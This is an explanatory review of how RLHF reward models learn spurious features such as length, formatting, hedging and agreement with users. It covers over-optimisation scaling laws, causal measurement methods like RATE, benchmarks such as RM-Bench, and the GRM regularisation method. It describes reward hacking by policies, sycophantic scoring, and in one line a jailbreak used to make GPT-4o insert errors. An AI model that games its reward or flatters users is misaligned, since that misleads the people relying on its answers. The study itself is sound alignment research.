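# Causal and hidden-state-regularised reward models: attempts to stop reward models learning spurious features

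## Reward models and the features they should ignore

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to a language model's responses. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making a language model answer as people want. Human raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model for this stage because human raters could not read everything the language model writes.

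A chosen response may be more accurate than the rejected one, but it may also be longer, more neatly formatted or more flattering to the user, and a reward model can learn any of these differences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls the result feature-level exploitation, in which the language model amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores but don't help with the task. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by constraining what the reward model represents internally, or by reasoning about which features should cause a high score. Every such method needs a source of information about which features to ignore.

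### How a reward model is built and trained

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model that they have already fine-tuned on example conversations and feed it a prompt x and a response y. The network computes a hidden state h, a vector that often has several thousand entries. A reward head, typically a single linear layer, then turns h into one number:

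r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

The reward head can use only what the hidden state h contains. Because h comes from a model trained on general text, it encodes length, tone and layout as well as whatever it encodes about correctness, and the head can put weight on any of them.

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend on the two scores:

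P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the raters' actual choices:

Loss = −average over pairs of ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair with equal scores has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training on a pair raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The gradient with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability that the model gives to the rejected response, so the pairs it ranks wrongly affect training most.

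The loss depends only on differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the fit, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The loss also has no term for why a response was chosen, so a feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss whether or not it is related to quality.

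### How the score steers a language model

The language model that developers optimise against the score is the policy. The simplest method, best-of-n, leaves its weights alone: the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The alternative is to change the weights by reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

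maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is the policy before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. For best-of-n the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this exact solution as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. A score gap of g between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by exp(g/β). The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference to raise the score, but it contains no information about where the score is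 wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point and add that a policy should move away from the reference wherever the improvement is certain.

### A reward model that uses only length

Suppose that every preference pair contains one response of 100 words and one of 200, and that raters chose the longer one in 70% of pairs. Take a reward model whose score depends on length alone, and write g for the gap between its scores for the long and the short response. Its expected loss is

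−0.7 ln σ(g) − 0.3 ln σ(−g)

The derivative is zero where σ(g) = 0.7, so the best gap is g = ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61, even though the model has no access to the content.

On new pairs of the same kind, the length model is right 70% of the time. That accuracy is not obviously suspicious, because Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters on human choices between summaries, and those models averaged 66% to 71% on held-out pairs. On data where raters chose the shorter response in 70% of pairs, the length model is right 30% of the time, and its loss of 0.95 is worse than that of a model that gives every response the same score.

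Best-of-n selection with this score returns the longest draft, regardless of content. If the score is linear in length, it rises by 0.85 per 100 words without limit, so a 2,000-word draft scores about 15 points higher than a 200-word one, even though no training pair contained a response that long. Under the KL penalty, the result depends on β. At β = 1, the odds of the 200-word response over the 100-word one are multiplied by 7/3, which is the raters' ratio. At β = 0.1, they are multiplied by (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800, which makes the policy nearly certain to produce the longer of the two even though the raters' preference for it was moderate.

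### Over-optimisation and gold rewards

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Finding where this starts requires measuring real quality many times, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

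The gold reward rose at first and later declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

In these formulas α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty above. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, although below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, and did not raise the gold reward available at a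 given distance from the reference. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

They use length to illustrate how the decline happens. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy extrapolates, and selection keeps favouring length after it stops helping. They report that policies in other experiments produced very long answers when a short one would have been better. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length, and a length correction in the training objective did not reduce the over-optimisation.

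Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design with current models to measure how much extra data helps. A gold model of 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n ran up to n = 8,192. The highest gold reward attainable with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that increases by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000. On clean labels, this curve fitted better than the plain logarithm for the two larger proxies, but for the smallest it was unclear which fitted better. According to their theory, the KL budget should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

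In both experiments the labels come from the gold reward itself, so quality means whatever the gold model scores highly. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Aouad and colleagues added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, but the noise was random given the two scores and did not favour long responses. More data can average out noise of this kind, but not a systematic bias among raters.

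### Spurious features and counterfactual invariance

A spurious feature is a property of a response that predicts the preference labels but does not make the response better by the standard the designers intend. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supplied the formal requirement that most of the causal work on reward models builds on. Let Z be the feature that should not matter and X the input. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z and all else stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

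f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to reward models, with the prompt and response together as X. For length, the definition requires a reward model to give the same score to a response and to a longer or shorter version that is identical in every other respect. Strictly, the definition allows exceptions of probability zero.

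Length can come to predict the labels in at least two ways:

```
Length accompanies quality

    informativeness --> quality --> label
    informativeness --> length

Length sways the rater

    quality --> label
    length  --> label
```

Length can correlate with quality because informative answers are both better and longer, even when raters respond only to quality. In that case, a reward model that could recover quality perfectly from the hidden state would give length no weight, because length would add nothing to the prediction. Actual reward models recover quality imperfectly, so they use length as a proxy for it. Better features or more data should reduce this reliance on length.

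When length sways the rater, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough, it still predicts the label after quality is accounted for, so even a perfect predictor of the labels has to use it. Wang and colleagues include this effect in their diagram as an arrow from the spurious feature to the label. They class spurious correlations in general as an error that no amount of data removes, and they suggest that more data may even make the resulting reward hacking worse. The first claim is right when length sways the rater, but it is too strong when length merely accompanies quality, given the effect of extra comparisons in the gold-reward experiments.

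"Causal" can also mean two things when length sways a rater, because length then affects the label without affecting quality. Yang and colleagues describe spurious features as those "not causally related to human labels". By that definition, a length bias in the raters would not be spurious, though their method, CausalRM, is meant to exclude length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty more openly. They claim to learn "true" causality, but explain in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes is true. Veitch and colleagues say the analyst must judge case by case whether a dependence is spurious.

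Length may also affect quality, since a longer answer has room for more detail. Veitch and colleagues allow for this by dividing the input into three parts: one that Z does not influence, one that Z influences but that does not affect the label, and one that Z influences and that does affect the label. In their example, an enthusiastic product reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful as a result. An invariant predictor can use only the part that Z does not influence, so strict invariance to length would discard such detail.

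Researchers cannot check counterfactual invariance directly, because the counterfactual response is never in the data, but they can test for the statistical independence it implies. Under some causal structures, an invariant score must be independent of Z, and under others it must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. The Causal Reward Model of Wang and colleagues penalises departures from such independence. Veitch and colleagues warn that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and that enforcing the wrong condition for the true causal structure may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information.

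### Why preference labels cannot settle which features are spurious

A dataset might contain only pairs in which the longer response is also more detailed, with the same differences in length and detail in every pair. If a reward model gives *a* points for the extra detail and *b* points for the extra length, its loss on this dataset depends only on *a* + *b*. Putting all the weight on detail therefore fits the data as well as putting it all on length, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this.

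Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state conditions under which preference data reveal causal effects. No hidden factor may influence both which texts a rater sees and what that rater prefers, the model must capture every feature that matters to the rater, and every combination of features must have some chance of appearing. Perfectly correlated features break the last condition. Strongly correlated features technically satisfy it but require a lot of data. To measure this, the researchers built training sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two features in the training sets and made it negative in the out-of-distribution test pairs.

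| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changes, so a developer who checks only held-out pairs would miss the problem. Across UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

The condition about hidden factors fails easily too, because users often write the prompts whose responses they then judge. In a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on data where this pairing held without exception. All three scored below 55% when they had to judge helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts and harmlessness on the helpfulness prompts.

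Even without any manipulation of the data, reward models trained on the same labels can learn to prefer different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size on the same labels, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. The 25 models had almost identical accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant dialogue. Averaging several models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models all shared some errors.

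These features tend to occur together, but an experimenter could in principle separate them by varying length and detail independently. The experiment would show whether length affects the raters' labels, but not whether they value length or are biased towards it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this obstacle. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, which contains all of a person's biases, applied to a reward function, which contains what the person wants. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even complete knowledge of the behaviour rules out no reward function. For example, a person who pursues a goal competently acts the same way as a person who has the opposite goal but always chooses the worst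 action for achieving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of behaviour need not be the right one. Degenerate explanations, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, are among the simplest available, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of the argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, and they call the results semi-formal. They study an agent acting step by step in an environment, but preference labels are behaviour too. A rater who values length produces the same labels as one who values quality and mistakes length for it, so choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about what raters ought to care about.

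### The extra information a method can bring

Methods for making reward models ignore spurious features differ mainly in where that assumption enters.

- Pretrained features. The original language model learned its distinctions from far more text than any preference dataset contains, and a method can stop reward training from overwriting them. The disagreement between pretraining seeds shows how much these features decide. They include length and tone, however, so their presence alone does not mark anything as spurious.
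- A named feature. The designer declares that length, say, should not count, measures it, and trains the model not to depend on it. The judgement is explicit, but it covers only the features on the list, and Yang and colleagues object that nobody can anticipate every pattern a policy might exploit.
- A preference for compression. The method squeezes the hidden state so that it keeps only what predicts the label, with no need to name anything. But length is cheap to encode and does predict the label. In their survey Wang and colleagues argue that when training reduces complex preferences to a single score, superficial traits such as verbosity are what survives.
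- Rewritten responses. A person or a language model produces a version of the response with the same content and a different length or style, as an approximation to the missing counterfactual. Whoever rewrites decides what counts as content. It is also hard to do well: Wang, Zhao and colleagues give the case of cutting a response of length 100 to 50.
- Another model's judgement. A second language model says which response is better or which of its qualities matter. The reward model then inherits that model's blind spots.

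*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses the reasons raters give for their choices to separate the features behind a choice from those that merely went with it. In its tests on simulated robot tasks, baselines without reasons soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew, which the paper attributes to a growing reliance on spurious features. Reasons cost money to collect, and raters who don't notice that length influences them won't mention it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer to change how the pairs are made, varying features deliberately instead of leaving them to the language model. This breaks the correlation between length and quality, but it doesn't settle whether the raters were right to prefer the longer answer.

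## Measuring how much a reward model responds to style

Several groups had noticed that RLHF makes a language model's answers longer, but most treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length. They trained LLaMA-7B reward models and policies on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, often with an instruction to make one of them unhelpful.

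| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Correlation of score and length within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

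For the second row, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer responses. Few WebGPT or Stack responses from before and after PPO fell into the same bins, so these estimates are fragile. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths before and after PPO closer together and gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack may look better partly because its responses were already near the length limit before PPO.

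The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that contains nothing except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did. The judges were language models prompted to imitate human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may be biased towards length. A control experiment suggests that such a bias doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave win rates of only 48%, 57% and 52%, although on WebGPT and RLCD these responses were longer than those of the length-trained policy. Training on length under a KL penalty therefore changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevented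 padding and repetition, so the policy produced longer responses by writing more descriptively.

The experiment used small models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that, as judged by simulated evaluators, those reward models added little that a length formula could not. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers can be more informative, so the result does not show that the extra length was worthless.

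Their attempt to remove the bias from the data is also hard to interpret. They discarded pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between score and length vanished and accuracy fell by eight to nine points, but on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The RLCD reward model may have kept using length or some other feature that longer responses tend to have.

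### Why a correlation is not an effect

A reward model that rewards detail but not length will still produce scores that correlate with length, because detailed answers tend to be longer. The correlation also depends on the responses in the evaluation data, so it can change even if the reward model doesn't.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, separate the two quantities. Let W be 1 for responses with some attribute, such as being long, and 0 for the others. The naive measure compares two groups of different responses:

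naive difference = average score where W = 1 − average score where W = 0

The causal effect compares two versions of the same response, y(1) and y(0), which differ only in W:

effect = average of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

The definition of counterfactual invariance uses these same counterfactual responses. If a reward model is invariant to W, the effect of W is zero on every response, so the average effect is also zero. An average of zero doesn't establish invariance, because the model could give longer responses higher rewards on some prompts and lower rewards on others.

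Since the counterfactual version is never in the data, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) uses a language model to write an approximation of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each response in a dataset by whether it has the attribute.
2. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite the response so that it has the opposite value, and to change nothing else.
3. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite the result back to the original value.
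4. Score both rewrites, subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and average over the dataset.

The comparison is between two rewrites and excludes the original response. GPT-4o tends to tidy whatever it rewrites, so comparing an original with a rewrite would count the tidying as part of the attribute's effect. Because GPT-4o wrote both rewrites, the effects of tidying should cancel on average.

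### A numerical example

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They put typos into 30% of the words in reviews that begin with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. A reward model has no reason to care about a review's first letter, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. Two of the reviews received these scores:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Rewritten back |
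|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

With only these two reviews, the three ways of estimating the effect of a vowel give:

naive: −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4

original against one rewrite: average of (−7.6 + 5.6) and (−5.2 + 5.2) = −1.0

RATE: average of (−5.6 + 5.6) and (−5.2 + 5.1) = −0.05

When GPT-4o rewrote the first review to change its first letter, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose by two points. The single-rewrite estimate attributes that rise to the new first letter. RATE compares two typo-free versions, and their scores barely differ. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

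In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made length increasingly correlated with positive sentiment in the data. The naive estimate of the effect of length rose with the correlation. The RATE estimate again stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero but drifted downwards.

RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the naive measure did on real reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in chat, safety and reasoning. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. In one of their examples, an informal answer about shooter games scored 0.117, its longer rewrite 0.155, and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. The original lacked capital letters, so most of the apparent reward for length was probably a reward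 for tidier writing. Across the eight length examples printed from this dataset, the average estimate falls from 0.019 with one rewrite to 0.002 with two, but eight responses are far too few to establish the size of the effect.

The company NCSOFT retrained a reward model called FsfairX to reduce several biases, including length bias. RATE's estimate of the improvement on length was smaller than the naive comparison suggested, and the retraining may have introduced a penalty on complex writing.

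### Where the rewrites go wrong

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must follow the same distribution in both rewrite directions, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. Correcting typos fits both assumptions well.

Length fits them less well, because GPT-4o lengthens an answer by adding explanations and shortens it by cutting them. These two operations have different side effects, and the added explanations may be useful. RATE therefore measures the effect of length together with whatever else GPT-4o changes to produce it. A small estimate would still show that length and elaboration combined add little to the reward. If the estimate were large, it would be unclear whether the reward model was responding to the word count or to the extra content.

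Some attributes also don't apply to every response. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it wrote a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". There is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so Reber and colleagues check samples by eye. They estimate effects on the reward model alone, and note that it isn't clear how these effects carry over to a policy trained against it.

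RATE doesn't show whether an effect is a fault. A reward model should respond to helpfulness, but the researcher has to decide whether it should respond to length.

### RM-Bench: style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of that judgement by setting style against correctness. Most earlier benchmarks took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes both responses for about four fifths of the prompts. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and used reference answers or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. The safety pairs contrast appropriate answers with needless refusals,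 or refusals with harmful answers from an uncensored model.

Each response then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's usual output is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o removes the Markdown to produce a detailed plain version, and summarises that version to produce a concise one. In chat, the correct responses average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in the detailed plain style and 423 with Markdown. Three versions of the chosen response against three of the rejected one make nine comparisons per prompt:

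| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones the wrong response does. A reward model that scored responses only by how elaborate their style was would get every Easy comparison right and every Hard one wrong. It would do no better than chance on the Normal ones, and its average across all three would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

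An example about Schrödinger's cat shows why small biases matter in a reward model. One model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

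Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models when they released the benchmark. One of the best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% but got only 46.6% of the Hard comparisons right, which is below chance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives more recent figures, including results for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which it describes as the leader on RewardBench in December 2025.

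| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 with a length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |

In the same experiments, the 70-billion-parameter model was right on 96.6% of the RewardBench pairs but only 52.4% of the pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, and guessing would score 50%. The comparison doesn't include the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose developers curated the training data partly to remove the preference for verbosity, so some current reward models may do better than 52.4%.

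The length correction in the third row estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts that effect. It raises Hard accuracy by 30 points and lowers Easy accuracy by 29, so the average barely changes. The corrected model does worse when the right answer is the elaborate one. Hard accuracy alone would make this look like a large success, so a developer has to compare the Easy and Hard figures to tell whether a bias has gone or merely reversed.

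RM-Bench measures how often style outweighs correctness, so a reward model that strongly favours Markdown could still score well if it penalised errors even more strongly. RM-Bench also creates its style variants with a single rewrite, without RATE's second rewrite. A 40-token summary omits most of the content of a 351-token answer, so the concise and detailed versions differ in more than style. *SteerRM* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) isolates formatting better by comparing a Markdown response with the same text stripped of its markup.

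It is also unclear how well this accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. Liu and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with the quality of policies trained by PPO. Shinoda and colleagues found no such correlation with average accuracy when they used reward models to label training pairs for policies. The 70-billion-parameter model led on both benchmarks but was often no better as a labeller than much smaller models with a bias correction.

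### reWordBench: changes that should not matter

Another approach is to change the wording and check whether the reward model still ranks the responses the same way. *reWordBench* (Wu et al., 2025) transforms the prompts and responses of RewardBench in ways, such as paraphrasing, that preserve their meaning or at least which response is better. A reward model that relies on content should rank each pair as before, so any loss of accuracy on the transformed pairs is evidence that it relies on something else. The paper reports that leading reward models lost substantial accuracy after minor changes and in some cases fell below chance. The CROME paper, which introduces a method for training reward models on counterfactual pairs, later used the benchmark to test robustness.

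This design does not require assuming which styles people over-reward. But a paraphrase changes word choice, length and rhythm together, so a drop in accuracy shows that a reward model is brittle without showing which property caused the drop. The result also depends on the paraphrase keeping the meaning, and RATE has the same problem with its rewrites.

### The 2026 audit

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023 and built on the older DeBERTa architecture, is an example of a reward model from before developers began to correct for length.

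The length test uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long. The last column of the table gives the plain correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2.

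| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Score–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it favours the correct solution when it is much longer. The four newer models are biased against longer answers. The AllenAI model ranks a wrong answer above a correct one 19% of the time when both are short, and 44% of the time when the correct one is long. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for verbosity.

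The correlations in the last column are positive for all five models, including the four that penalise verbosity in the controlled test. This may be because RewardBench 2 mixes many prompts and kinds of response, and the better responses there are longer. A developer who relied on these correlations would conclude that the AllenAI model still over-rewards length and might correct it further in the wrong direction.

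A fairly small model produced each long solution in a single rewrite, so some may ramble or contain new mistakes, and part of the penalty could be deserved. Fein and colleagues' standard is that verbosity alone should not make a reward model rank a wrong answer above a right one, which still allows the model to take length into account. This standard is easy to apply in mathematics, but they acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended writing.

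To test expressions of doubt, the researchers put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the answer. On average, a correct answer beat an unhedged wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often when it was hedged. The drop was 9 points for DeBERTa and between 23 and 31 for the newer models. DeBERTa had less accuracy to lose, but the newer models clearly haven't solved this problem. When both answers were wrong, the leading Skywork model scored the hedged one higher in at most 10% of cases on each of the four question sets, although admitting doubt is the better behaviour there.

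Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, also persists. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the suggested answer in 24% of cases, Skywork-Llama-8B in 31%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B in 43%, the AllenAI model in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%. The filter matters because favouring the user's answer could be reasonable when a model can't identify the correct one.

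The order of the answer options also affected accuracy. The researchers moved the correct option through positions A to D and computed the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. On mathematics, it was 28 percentage points for DeBERTa and between 8 and 17 for the newer models on the same questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was about 5 points for the AllenAI model and 2 or less for the Skywork models. Removing a single direction from the hidden state reduced the length and hedging biases and some of the position bias, but not sycophancy, where it also suppressed agreement with users who were right.

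### Features nobody thought to vary

Each of these tests except reWordBench checks a list of style features chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues vary length and Markdown, and Fein and colleagues add hedging, agreement and position. A reward model could pass them all and still favour some turn of phrase that no researcher has examined. The length bins of Singhal and colleagues have an advantage because they are based on the outputs of a trained policy. On Stack, about half of the reward gain remained at equal length, so the policy had found something besides length that the reward model scored highly. The bins don't show what it was, or whether it was better content or another shortcut.

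Fein and colleagues also measured style without specifying a surface trait. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable a response was under that model compared with the others, as an indication of how closely it matched that model's style, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, at around 0.1, but reached as high as 0.37, and all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers interpreted this as contamination of the reward by familiar styles. However, like a correlation with length, their measure compares different responses and so doesn't separate style from quality. Text that resembles Qwen's output may score higher because it is better.

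## Preserving the language model's features: the Generalizable Reward Model

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) is trained to generate text and score responses at the same time. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that reward training damages features the language model learned during pretraining, and that a reward model judges unfamiliar responses better if its training preserves them. Training the model to generate text is meant to preserve these features. This method does not require anyone to list the style features the model should ignore.

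### How a new reward head can damage old features

The reward head replaces the language model's output layer and starts with random weights. Training then changes the head and the backbone, which is the rest of the network, together. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the hidden state of the chosen response by an amount proportional to

σ(−Δ) · w

and the hidden state of the rejected response by the same amount in the opposite direction. Here Δ is the gap between the two scores and w is the head's weight vector. Because w starts out random, the first updates move the hidden states in a direction that has nothing to do with what makes a response good. The head then learns to read the altered hidden states. On text like the training data, the two sets of changes fit each other, but on other text the hidden states may have shifted differently, so the head misreads them. Kumar and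 colleagues described this effect, feature distortion, in 2022, with experiments on computer vision.

Yang and colleagues looked for it in preference learning by training reward models on 8,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. In one version, they froze the backbone and trained only the head. They used two out-of-distribution test sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a set of human judgements on answers to the MT-Bench questions.

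| Trained on 8,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| Baseline, fully trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |

The model with a trained backbone scored 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment than the one with a frozen backbone, as expected if training distorts the backbone's features. The two models were level on MT-Bench, so the evidence comes from only one of the two test sets, and the figures have no error bars.

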